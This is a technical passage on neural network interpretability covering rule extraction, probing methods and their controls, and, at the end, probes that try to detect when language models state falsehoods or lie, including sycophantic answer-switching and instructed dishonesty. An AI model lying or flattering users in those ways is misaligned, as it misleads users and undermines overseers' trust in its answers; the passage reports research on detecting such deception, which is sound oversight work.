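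In another experiment, the researchers told people how often each rule was right. One rule about films was right in 518 of 995 cases, or 52%, and another in 29 of 55, or 53%. The first rule has far more evidence behind it, and the difference in success rates is too small to mean much. Across the film rules, people favoured those with higher success rates, but the number of cases had no detectable effect on their preferences.

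What people already know also affects how long they want an explanation to be. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand on a subject they were expected to know well, and smaller models easier on an unfamiliar one. They also cite 1993 work in which medical experts rejected the rules a program had learned because the rules were too short. Asking people which rules they find plausible mainly measures whether they will accept an explanation, and they could easily accept a wrong rule because it agrees with what they already believe.

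### From small models to large systems

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) describes an experiment in which online workers wrote their own labels for patterns found inside image-recognition networks, and the researchers measured how consistent the labels were. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) sets out a test of whether people understand a decision tree built from a network's concepts better than a weighted sum. Consistent labels show that different people see the same thing in a pattern, but not that the network uses the pattern as the label suggests or that people who know the label can predict the network's mistakes.

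An engineer auditing a large system has a different job from the participants in most of these studies. Lage and colleagues used at most ten lines of rules, not counting separate definitions, and asked each person 12 or 18 questions. XCON had 6,200 rules, and its maintainers trained for months. A maintainer doesn't read the whole program to answer each question, so it would make no sense to multiply one second per line by 6,200. Much of the work is deciding which rules to look at, and the experimenters had already done that for their participants.

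Experts also have more time, better tools and more knowledge of the subject. This might help them find faults that online workers miss, or it might make them too willing to accept rules that match their experience. Lage and colleagues wrote that future research would need to connect performance on their simple tasks to how well people find errors and decide whether to trust a model.

Researchers often use rules to explain neural networks but still seldom test whether the rules help people understand the networks. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Rules and decision trees were the most common form of explanation, but few of the studies had human participants.

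## Experiments in extracting rules from trained networks

Rule extraction produces explicit rules that reproduce what a trained network does. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) names credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where it can matter, because a model may need validation there before use. Researchers judge extracted rules partly by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the right answer, so rules that match a network on every input, including its mistakes, have perfect fidelity but imperfect accuracy.

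Some methods derive rules from the weights, one unit at a time. Others run the network on chosen inputs and fit rules to its outputs, without using the weights.

### Reading rules from the weights

For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs, P, Q and R, with weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. It switches on if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 3.5. One active input is not enough, since the largest weight is 2.1, but any two are, since the two smallest weights add up to 3.9. The unit therefore computes "at least two of P, Q and R".

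A program could find this by testing every combination of inputs and writing a rule for each one that is sufficient. This gives three rules ("P and Q", "P and R", "Q and R") and hides the simple pattern behind them. The number of combinations also doubles with every added input. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, instead searched directly for M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Suppose the unit has a fourth input, S, with a weight of 0.3. Their algorithm then works as follows:

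1. Group inputs with similar weights. P, Q and R form one group and S forms another.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, here 2.0 for P, Q and R.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. S can raise a total from 2.0 to 2.3 or from 4.0 to 4.3, but neither change crosses 3.5, so S goes. The algorithm also removes a group if no training example depends on it.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, to repair any errors that the earlier steps caused. Here 3.5 still works.
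5. Write the result as a rule: the unit is on if 2.0 × (number of active inputs among P, Q and R) is greater than 3.5.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least two of P, Q and R".

The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. The lender's network with units A and B breaks this assumption, because A can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If every active unit counted as 1, A + B would exceed 1.5 only when both units were active. The resulting rule, "approve if A and B are both on", matches the network in five of the eight cases. Lowering the threshold changes the rule to "approve if either is on", which also matches five cases.

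Towell and Shavlik also needed names for the hidden units. They began with rules from the biological literature, built a network with a unit for each concept in those rules, and trained it on examples to correct the rules. The extracted rules could then reuse the original names if training had not changed what the units stood for. They found that the meanings were usually stable, but their results apply to networks whose units had known meanings before training.

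They tested the method on two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, the short sequences where a cell begins reading a gene, using 106 examples. The other was to find the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a sequence, using 1,000 examples. The original rules classified 50% of the promoter examples correctly, but only because they rejected every example, and half of them were not promoters. On unseen examples, the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks in both problems.

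The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the method reduced it to nine rules. One rule requires at least three of five particular letters to appear at set positions. Others add and subtract weighted counts of matching letters, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky". A different method, which tests combinations of inputs, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and these were less accurate. The shorter list also showed that the network had learned to ignore the original rules' requirement that the DNA have a particular twist, which suggested that the twist mattered less than biologists had thought.

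On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 93% of the time for cutting points. Towell and Shavlik report 99% for promoters, although their breakdown implies slightly less, since agreement was 98% even where the network was right. Where the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 31% of the time for cutting points and 10% for promoters. Each promoter example has only two possible answers, so the rules were right in the other 90% of those cases. Towell and Shavlik think the method improved on the network by removing weak connections that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This is useful to a biologist looking for promoters, but someone who read the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them.

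Artificial problems allow a stricter test because the researchers know the correct rules in advance. In one, a figure belongs to a class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, whereas an M-of-N rule needs only "at least two of the six, and not at least three". Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 deliberately damaged versions of the rules and trained them on examples. With seven of these versions, the network could not learn its training examples. When a network learned the underlying rules, their method could recover those rules or something close to them.

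### Querying the network from outside

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided the assumptions about units by never looking at them. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree from the network's answers:

1. Run the network on every training example and record its answers, whether or not they are correct.
2. Start a tree with a single node that contains all the examples.
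3. Choose the unfinished node *n* with the highest value of reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree matches the network.
4. Generate extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to this node, and run the network on them. Continue until there are at least 1,000 cases to work with.
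5. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question.
6. Split the node in two. Run the network on more generated inputs, and finish either new node if nearly all of its cases get the same answer.
7. Repeat from step 3 until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches a size limit.

Applied to the lender's network, this approach could produce a tree that first tests for a past default. Applicants with a past default are approved if they have a guarantor, and the rest are approved if they have a steady income. The tree matches all eight of the network's decisions, but the other loan network would produce the same tree, even though it reaches those decisions differently.

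An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the examples, whereas TREPAN can always generate more examples. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and each tree was limited to 15 questions. All percentages in the table are for held-out test examples.

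| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's fidelity | Questions in extracted tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
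| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Rudin prefers to train a readable model from the start, but in these cases training a network first led to a better readable model than C4.5 could learn directly. More recent programs might do better than C4.5. Craven and Shavlik judged how comprehensible the trees were by their size and did not test them on people. The extracted trees had fewer questions, but some combined several conditions.

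### Finding automata in recurrent networks

The methods so far handle inputs of a fixed length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of activations, after each symbol. It resembles a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that accepts any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two, and the fourth rejects the string once it contains three 0s in a row, whatever follows.

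In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) extracted finite state automata from trained networks. Their method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal parts, usually two, which splits the space of possible network states into regions. Each region the network visits becomes a state of the automaton, and the symbol that moves the network from one region to another becomes a transition. A standard procedure then merges states that behave identically.

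In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the researchers had a program choose a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at. They trained small networks, with six or ten hidden units, on 1,000 strings that the automaton had labelled. Different networks, and different divisions of the hidden-unit space, produced different automata, many with more than 100 states, but one with ten states kept recurring. The researchers correctly guessed that this was the original.

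The extracted automaton was more accurate than the networks it came from. It made no mistakes on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the networks usually got fewer than 1% wrong, which could still mean hundreds of mistakes. As with the promoter rules, extraction had recovered what the network was supposed to learn and left out its errors. The selection method made this more likely, because small automata that many networks have in common are unlikely to include the peculiarities of any one network.

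Dividing up the state space becomes impractical for larger networks. Dividing the range of each of 50 hidden units into two parts gives 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) describes a method, first published in 2018, that starts with one region and adds more only when needed. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. One is whether the network accepts a given string, which a single run of the network answers. The other is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, and if not, where they differ. Checking infinitely many strings is impossible, so the method answers this query approximately, by comparing the proposed automaton with the rough one that the current regions define.

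Suppose the network should accept strings whose brackets balance, and that "(" and "((" lead it to the same region. If the proposed automaton puts these strings in different states, there must be an ending that, when added to both, makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. The ending ")" does this because it balances "(" but not "((", so the program runs the network on "()" and "(()". If the network classifies either string differently from the automaton, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton. If the network matches the automaton on both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it. The program repeats this process until the automaton and the regions are consistent or time runs out. Consistency does not prove that the automaton matches the network on every string.

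Weiss and colleagues tried this on 180 two-layer networks with up to 500 hidden units per layer, trained on random automata with five or ten states. Where the networks had learned their language perfectly, the extracted automata matched them on all the strings tested, and most extractions finished within 30 seconds. Dividing each unit's range in two, as in the 1992 work, produced some automata with around 100,000 states that still lacked transitions for many longer strings.

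The counterexamples also exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The first counterexamples had increasingly deep nesting, and each led to an automaton that could handle greater depth. Later, the search found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. In 400 seconds, counterexamples from random strings produced an automaton that handled nesting only to a depth of two, whereas the guided search reached a depth of eight.

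Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, and classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. The search quickly found that the network misclassified "25.net", which has no @ sign. But after 400 seconds the search had not produced a good automaton. The largest one it generated had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. This suggests that searching for disagreements can reveal faults in a network even when the extracted rules are poor.

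### From deep networks to transformers

Rules are harder to read from the weights of a deep network because each layer's rules take the previous layer's results as their conditions, so errors can build up. If the rules for each of ten layers were wrong on 5% of inputs, independently and without later layers correcting the errors, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of inputs would get through correctly. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, searched for M-of-N rules in each layer of several deep networks and found that only the final layer's rules were generally both simple and accurate. A rule for the final layer might link hidden features to a label, but the features themselves would still need explaining. Odense used images that highlight the relevant parts of the input to explain them.

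Odense argues that a symbolic system can represent almost any network to any desired accuracy, but may be no easier to interpret. A language whose basic operations resemble the network's own might give shorter descriptions. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced such a language for transformers, called RASP. Its "select" operation determines which positions in the text each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. Other operations act on each position separately, as a transformer's blocks of ordinary units do.

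A RASP program can reverse the word "cat" by numbering its positions 0, 1 and 2. To find the word's length, every position attends equally to all three positions and averages a value that is 1 at the start of the word and 0 elsewhere. The average is ⅓, so the length is 3. Each position then subtracts its own number from 2, which gives 2, 1 and 0, and copies the letter at the resulting position to produce "tac". The program uses attention twice, so a transformer that follows it needs at least two layers.

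*Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs of this kind into transformer weights. Because researchers already know the program, they can test whether an interpretability method finds it. The programs do small tasks, such as counting or sorting symbols. The compiler also keeps a program's variables separate inside the network, although nothing in training requires this separation. The work shows that transformer weights can implement a readable program, but not that training produces such weights.

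In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the network during training. Each attention component could read only certain variables and had to write its result to a new one, and every variable could take only a limited number of values. After training, a program could convert the network into Python code. The approach worked on short sorting and counting problems and on some simple language tasks, such as finding names in a sentence, but the networks did worse as the sequences grew longer. The code describes the network exactly because the network was built to be convertible, but it may still be long, and its variables lack meaningful names.

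An ordinary transformer has none of these restrictions. Its features can overlap, its attention can spread over many positions, and its activations can take any value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the aim of turning such a network's parameters into algorithms or pseudocode that people can follow. Researchers have done this by hand for a few small networks, including some that perform modular addition. Barez and colleagues compare the early extraction of automata to studies from 2023 and 2025 that found circuits in large language models. Unlike an automaton, which is a complete procedure that someone can run in place of the network, a circuit accounts for only part of what a network does.

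### Rare faults and high fidelity

Rules with 99% fidelity to a network can still miss every case of a fault that affects one input in a thousand. The damaged version of the lender's network, in which one weight is wrong, approves applicants who have an income, a past default and no guarantor. If one applicant in a thousand is in this group, the lender's original two rules match the damaged network 99.9% of the time. Anyone who used those rules to explain the damaged network would wrongly conclude that it never approves these applicants.

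Testing on a random sample may not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 applicants would contain nobody from this group about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the fault might appear as one disagreement among many harmless ones.

The extraction methods can make such omissions more likely. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm may drop connections that no training example depends on, even if a rare input does. TREPAN's formula gives higher scores to nodes that more inputs reach. A node with 95% fidelity that 40% of inputs reach scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that only 0.1% of inputs reach scores at most 0.001, even if the tree is wrong about all of them. In the experiments, TREPAN could also stop splitting a node once there was enough evidence that at least 95% of the cases there got the same answer.

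Whether TREPAN finds a rare fault depends on what makes the fault rare. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so if incomes are common overall, it would generate many applicants with an income, a past default and no guarantor, even if real applicants seldom have this combination. It would probably find that the damaged network approves them. But if the network wrongly approved everyone in an occupation that only one applicant in a thousand has, the faulty cases would make up only about 0.1% of a typical node, and TREPAN could finish the node without finding them.

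Defenders of rule extraction can reply that fidelity can also be measured on unusual inputs. A lender worried about past defaults can generate applicants who have defaulted and report fidelity for them separately. The original rules have 0% fidelity to the damaged network on the group it wrongly approves. A tester could also replace reach(*n*) in TREPAN's formula with a measure of the harm an error would do. Weiss and colleagues go further by searching directly for disagreements, which is how they found errors that large test sets had missed.

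This reply works well when the tester knows which cases matter or can search the inputs effectively. Bracket strings and email addresses have precise definitions, so when the network and the extracted automaton disagree, anyone can tell which is wrong. It is much harder to define every dangerous answer a language model might give, or to guess which unusual wording would produce it. The reply therefore answers the objection for faults that someone has thought to look for, but high fidelity on the chosen cases is little evidence of fidelity on others.

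Extraction now accounts for a minority of research on symbolic explanations. Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extracted symbolic knowledge from networks, 71 built such knowledge into training, and 123 combined networks with symbolic components. The number of extraction studies levelled off after 2020 while the other two approaches grew. They still recommend extraction for people who need to explain a model's decisions but cannot retrain it, and warn that extracted rules can diverge from the model they describe. They also found that evaluation methods vary widely, and urge researchers to report both the faithfulness and the accuracy of explanations.

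## Probing experiments and their controls

A set of rules can match a network's outputs even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the rules' steps. Researchers who want to know whether a network has an internal state for a concept, such as "noun" or "past default", usually begin by training a probe on its activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept. Much of the research on probes since 2018 has been about how little else researchers can conclude from a successful probe.

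### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used probes to study whether language models distinguish true statements from false ones. One of their experiments went like this:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and labelled each as true or false.
2. They ran a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on every statement and saved the activation vector at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. Each vector has 4,096 entries.
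3. They trained a probe on 1,116 of the vectors to predict the labels. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.
4. They tested the probe on the other 478 vectors.
5. They repeated the process for each of the model's 32 layers.

A logistic probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a direction, and w · h is h measured along that direction. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest.

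A simpler method needs no gradual training. It averages the vectors of the examples with the property, averages the others, and subtracts:

w = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

The two methods can give different results on the lender's network with hidden units A and B. The four approved applicants have the vectors (0, 2), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1.75, 0.75). The four refused ones have (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with a mean of (0.5, 0.25). The difference between the means is (1.25, 0.5). The dot product of each vector with this difference is 1, 2.5, 3.75 and 3 for the approved applicants, and 0, 1.25, 0.5 and 1.25 for the refused ones. The first approved applicant scores lower than two of the refused ones, so no cut-off classifies more than seven of the eight correctly. A logistic probe with w = (4, 4) and b = −6 classifies all eight correctly.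 It gives (2, 0) an approval probability of σ(2), or 0.88, and (1, 0) a probability of σ(−2), or 0.12. The failure of one kind of probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

Many studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks the examples in reverse. The difference-of-means direction ranks 14 of the 16 pairs of approved and refused applicants correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875.

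### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe can find a property only if some direction in the activations tracks it. The linear representation hypothesis, as formulated in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal partly to a 2013 finding about the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. The pattern was less regular than this example suggests, since 75% of such analogies could be solved with one widely used set of word vectors in one test, but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

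The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent all features this way, and the weak form is that they represent some this way. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single line cannot capture because it would put the neighbouring days Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Some models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding, and one type of recurrent network records a word's position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. One could defend the strong form by treating the circle's two coordinates as linear features, but this makes the hypothesis less useful for explaining a network, because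 neither coordinate is a concept that people use.

The weak form has the opposite problem, since hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. They illustrate this with a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the network did not encode the board linearly. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the network did encode the board linearly, but in terms the first researchers had not tried.

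### Early results on depth and grammar

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to follow what happens from layer to layer, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. They found that linear classifiers could separate the categories more easily at each successive layer. Training required this separation only at the last layer, so the gradual improvement was an indirect result.

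Language researchers then used probes to look for grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a sentence's syntax tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains that the distance between two words in the tree is the number of steps it takes to walk from one to the other. In "The dogs near the cat bark", "dogs" and "bark" are one step apart because "dogs" is the subject of "bark". "Cat" stands right next to "bark" but is further from it in the tree. The probe learns a table of numbers, B, that transforms each word's vector so that

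distance between B·h₁ and B·h₂ ≈ number of steps between the two words

A standard algorithm then rebuilds the tree by repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word not yet connected.

Hewitt and Manning found that such a transformation exists for language models trained on ordinary text without labelled trees. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up on a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 transformer. A single structural probe could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages studied, which suggests that the model encodes their grammar in a shared way. In most languages, though, probes did better with one school's way of drawing the trees than with another's, so the results depend partly on which grammar the researcher uses.

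These results were impressive, but the probe may have learned the grammar from its labels, with the language model passing on only the words. A program that learns to draw syntax trees from labelled examples is a parser, and *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) says that the main difference between a parser and a syntactic probe is the researcher's intent.

### Control tasks and selectivity

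To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that no language model could have prepared for. The original task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "dog" drew the label for past-tense verbs, the right answer for "dog" was always "past-tense verb". Grammar doesn't help with this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

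selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and compared it with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Activations from | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
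| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| linear | untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear one are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can also memorise nearly all of the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

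The control also changes the comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than its first layer or an untrained network, even though its accuracy is lower than the first layer's and barely above the untrained network's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words, which often works because most words usually have the same part of speech. They proposed thinking of probes as craftspeople instead of thermometers, since the result depends on both the representation and the probe's ability to learn the task.

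Some researchers have criticised selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, so it seems odd to penalise a probe for doing it well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got about 74% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They concluded that using random labels does not guarantee that success is due to the probe alone.

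Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had detected something besides position.

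### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic objection, which applies however well a probe performs. They measured what a probe could find as mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's part of speech before anyone looks at the activations, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They then compared the activations R with the original sentence S:

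1. The network computes the activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information. So I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could work out the sentence from the activations.
3. Working it out is also processing. So I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

The activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and this is true of any network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not. (The lender's network doesn't meet this condition, because two different applicants both produce the vector (1, 0).) On this view, learning the task and finding what the activations encode are the same thing, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. But they would learn only about English from a perfect probe, and nothing about the network.

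Real probes are imperfect, so Pimentel and colleagues also ran experiments, comparing BERT with fixed word vectors, which ignore context. In English, the fixed vectors reduced uncertainty about part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In the other six it did equally well or slightly worse, which is impossible in theory and reflects how hard it is to train a probe on limited data.

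The usual answer to the objection is that probing measures how easy information is to extract, not how much there is. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information about whether it shows a dog, but a linear probe on the pixels would do badly. If a linear probe does well on a late layer, the network has already done most of the computation needed to recognise dogs. Later layers can perform only a limited computation, so information that a simple probe can read is more likely to be in a form they can use. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that simple probes may have this advantage, but complained that almost nobody had defined ease of extraction.

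Some later work scores probes on their complexity as well as their accuracy. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, because either measure is easy to game when reported alone.

### Properties the network does not need

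Even information that is easy to extract may play no part in what the network does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on language tasks and controlled whether the answer depended on a property such as verb tense or subject number. Probes recovered the property about equally well whether or not the task required it. This happened even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so the information could not have come from vectors trained for another purpose.

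The lender's network shows how this can happen. Of the four approved applicants, the two with a past default have the vectors (0, 2) and (2, 1), and the two without one have (2, 0) and (3, 0). A probe can identify the defaulters perfectly by checking whether B is above 0.5. But the network's final step uses only the sum A + B, which is 2 and 3 for the defaulters and also 2 and 3 for the others, so it does not separate the two groups.

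Researchers still run into this limit with current models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes language models trained to update their estimates of a user's preferences. Probes could decode the estimates from the middle layers onwards, but errors in the decoded estimates had no significant relationship with errors in the models' choices. The researchers concluded that they could not determine from the probes whether the models used the estimates.

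### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

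Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, reproduced the effect using a BERT model with random weights. They gave it sentences from film reviews, and a probe on its activations predicted whether each review was positive more accurately than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about films or English. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick up which words are present, and words like "awful" help predict whether a review is positive. This result is expected from Pimentel and colleagues' argument.

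Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and on B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three copies out of 100 match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means random networks rarely do as well.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of published result, using 100 random networks for each. For the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third result was that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, which had been used to claim that language models encode a map of the world.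 In a small model called Pythia-160m, the vectors for the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the original vectors, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than random layers. So the model builds up some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

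A network can fail a test and still contain the information, because the words alone may reveal most of it or the sample may be too small (the film experiment used 1,000 sentences). Random weights are only one possible comparison. Keeping the word vectors and randomising the layers above them, as in the map experiment, shows what those layers contribute, while a partly trained copy shows what later training added. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to say which alternative explanation they have ruled out, and consider beating a random network an easy test to pass.

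### Probes for truth

Probes attracted wider interest when researchers began using them to look for representations of truth. A language model can produce a false statement whether or not it represents the correct fact internally, and readers can't tell which from the output alone. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a linear direction was enough to separate them and also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

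The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements negated with "not". They also objected on conceptual grounds that a probe could have learned any of the many properties that correlate with truth in a typical set of examples, such as being widely believed or resembling sentences in the training text.

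Poulis and colleagues have since shown how the failure with "not" can arise. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other statements of that form. On negated statements its AUROC was close to 0, which means it scored false statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that detected whether the city and country match would give these results, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although Paris and Australia don't match. In the middle layers the problem went away, and a direction that tracks truth with or without "not" became dominant. An earlier study had concluded that models encode truth in two dimensions, one affected by negation and one not. Poulis and colleagues think that study examined a layer partway through this change.

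Other failures persisted. A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore did represent the information for longer lists, but along a different direction. The same happened with arithmetic when a sum had more than one step. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, changed the direction almost completely. These experiments covered models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

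In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on different kinds of truth. Probes trained on one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four, but scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked a science question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and counted it as a lie if the model switched. To test the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements the unexpected ones.

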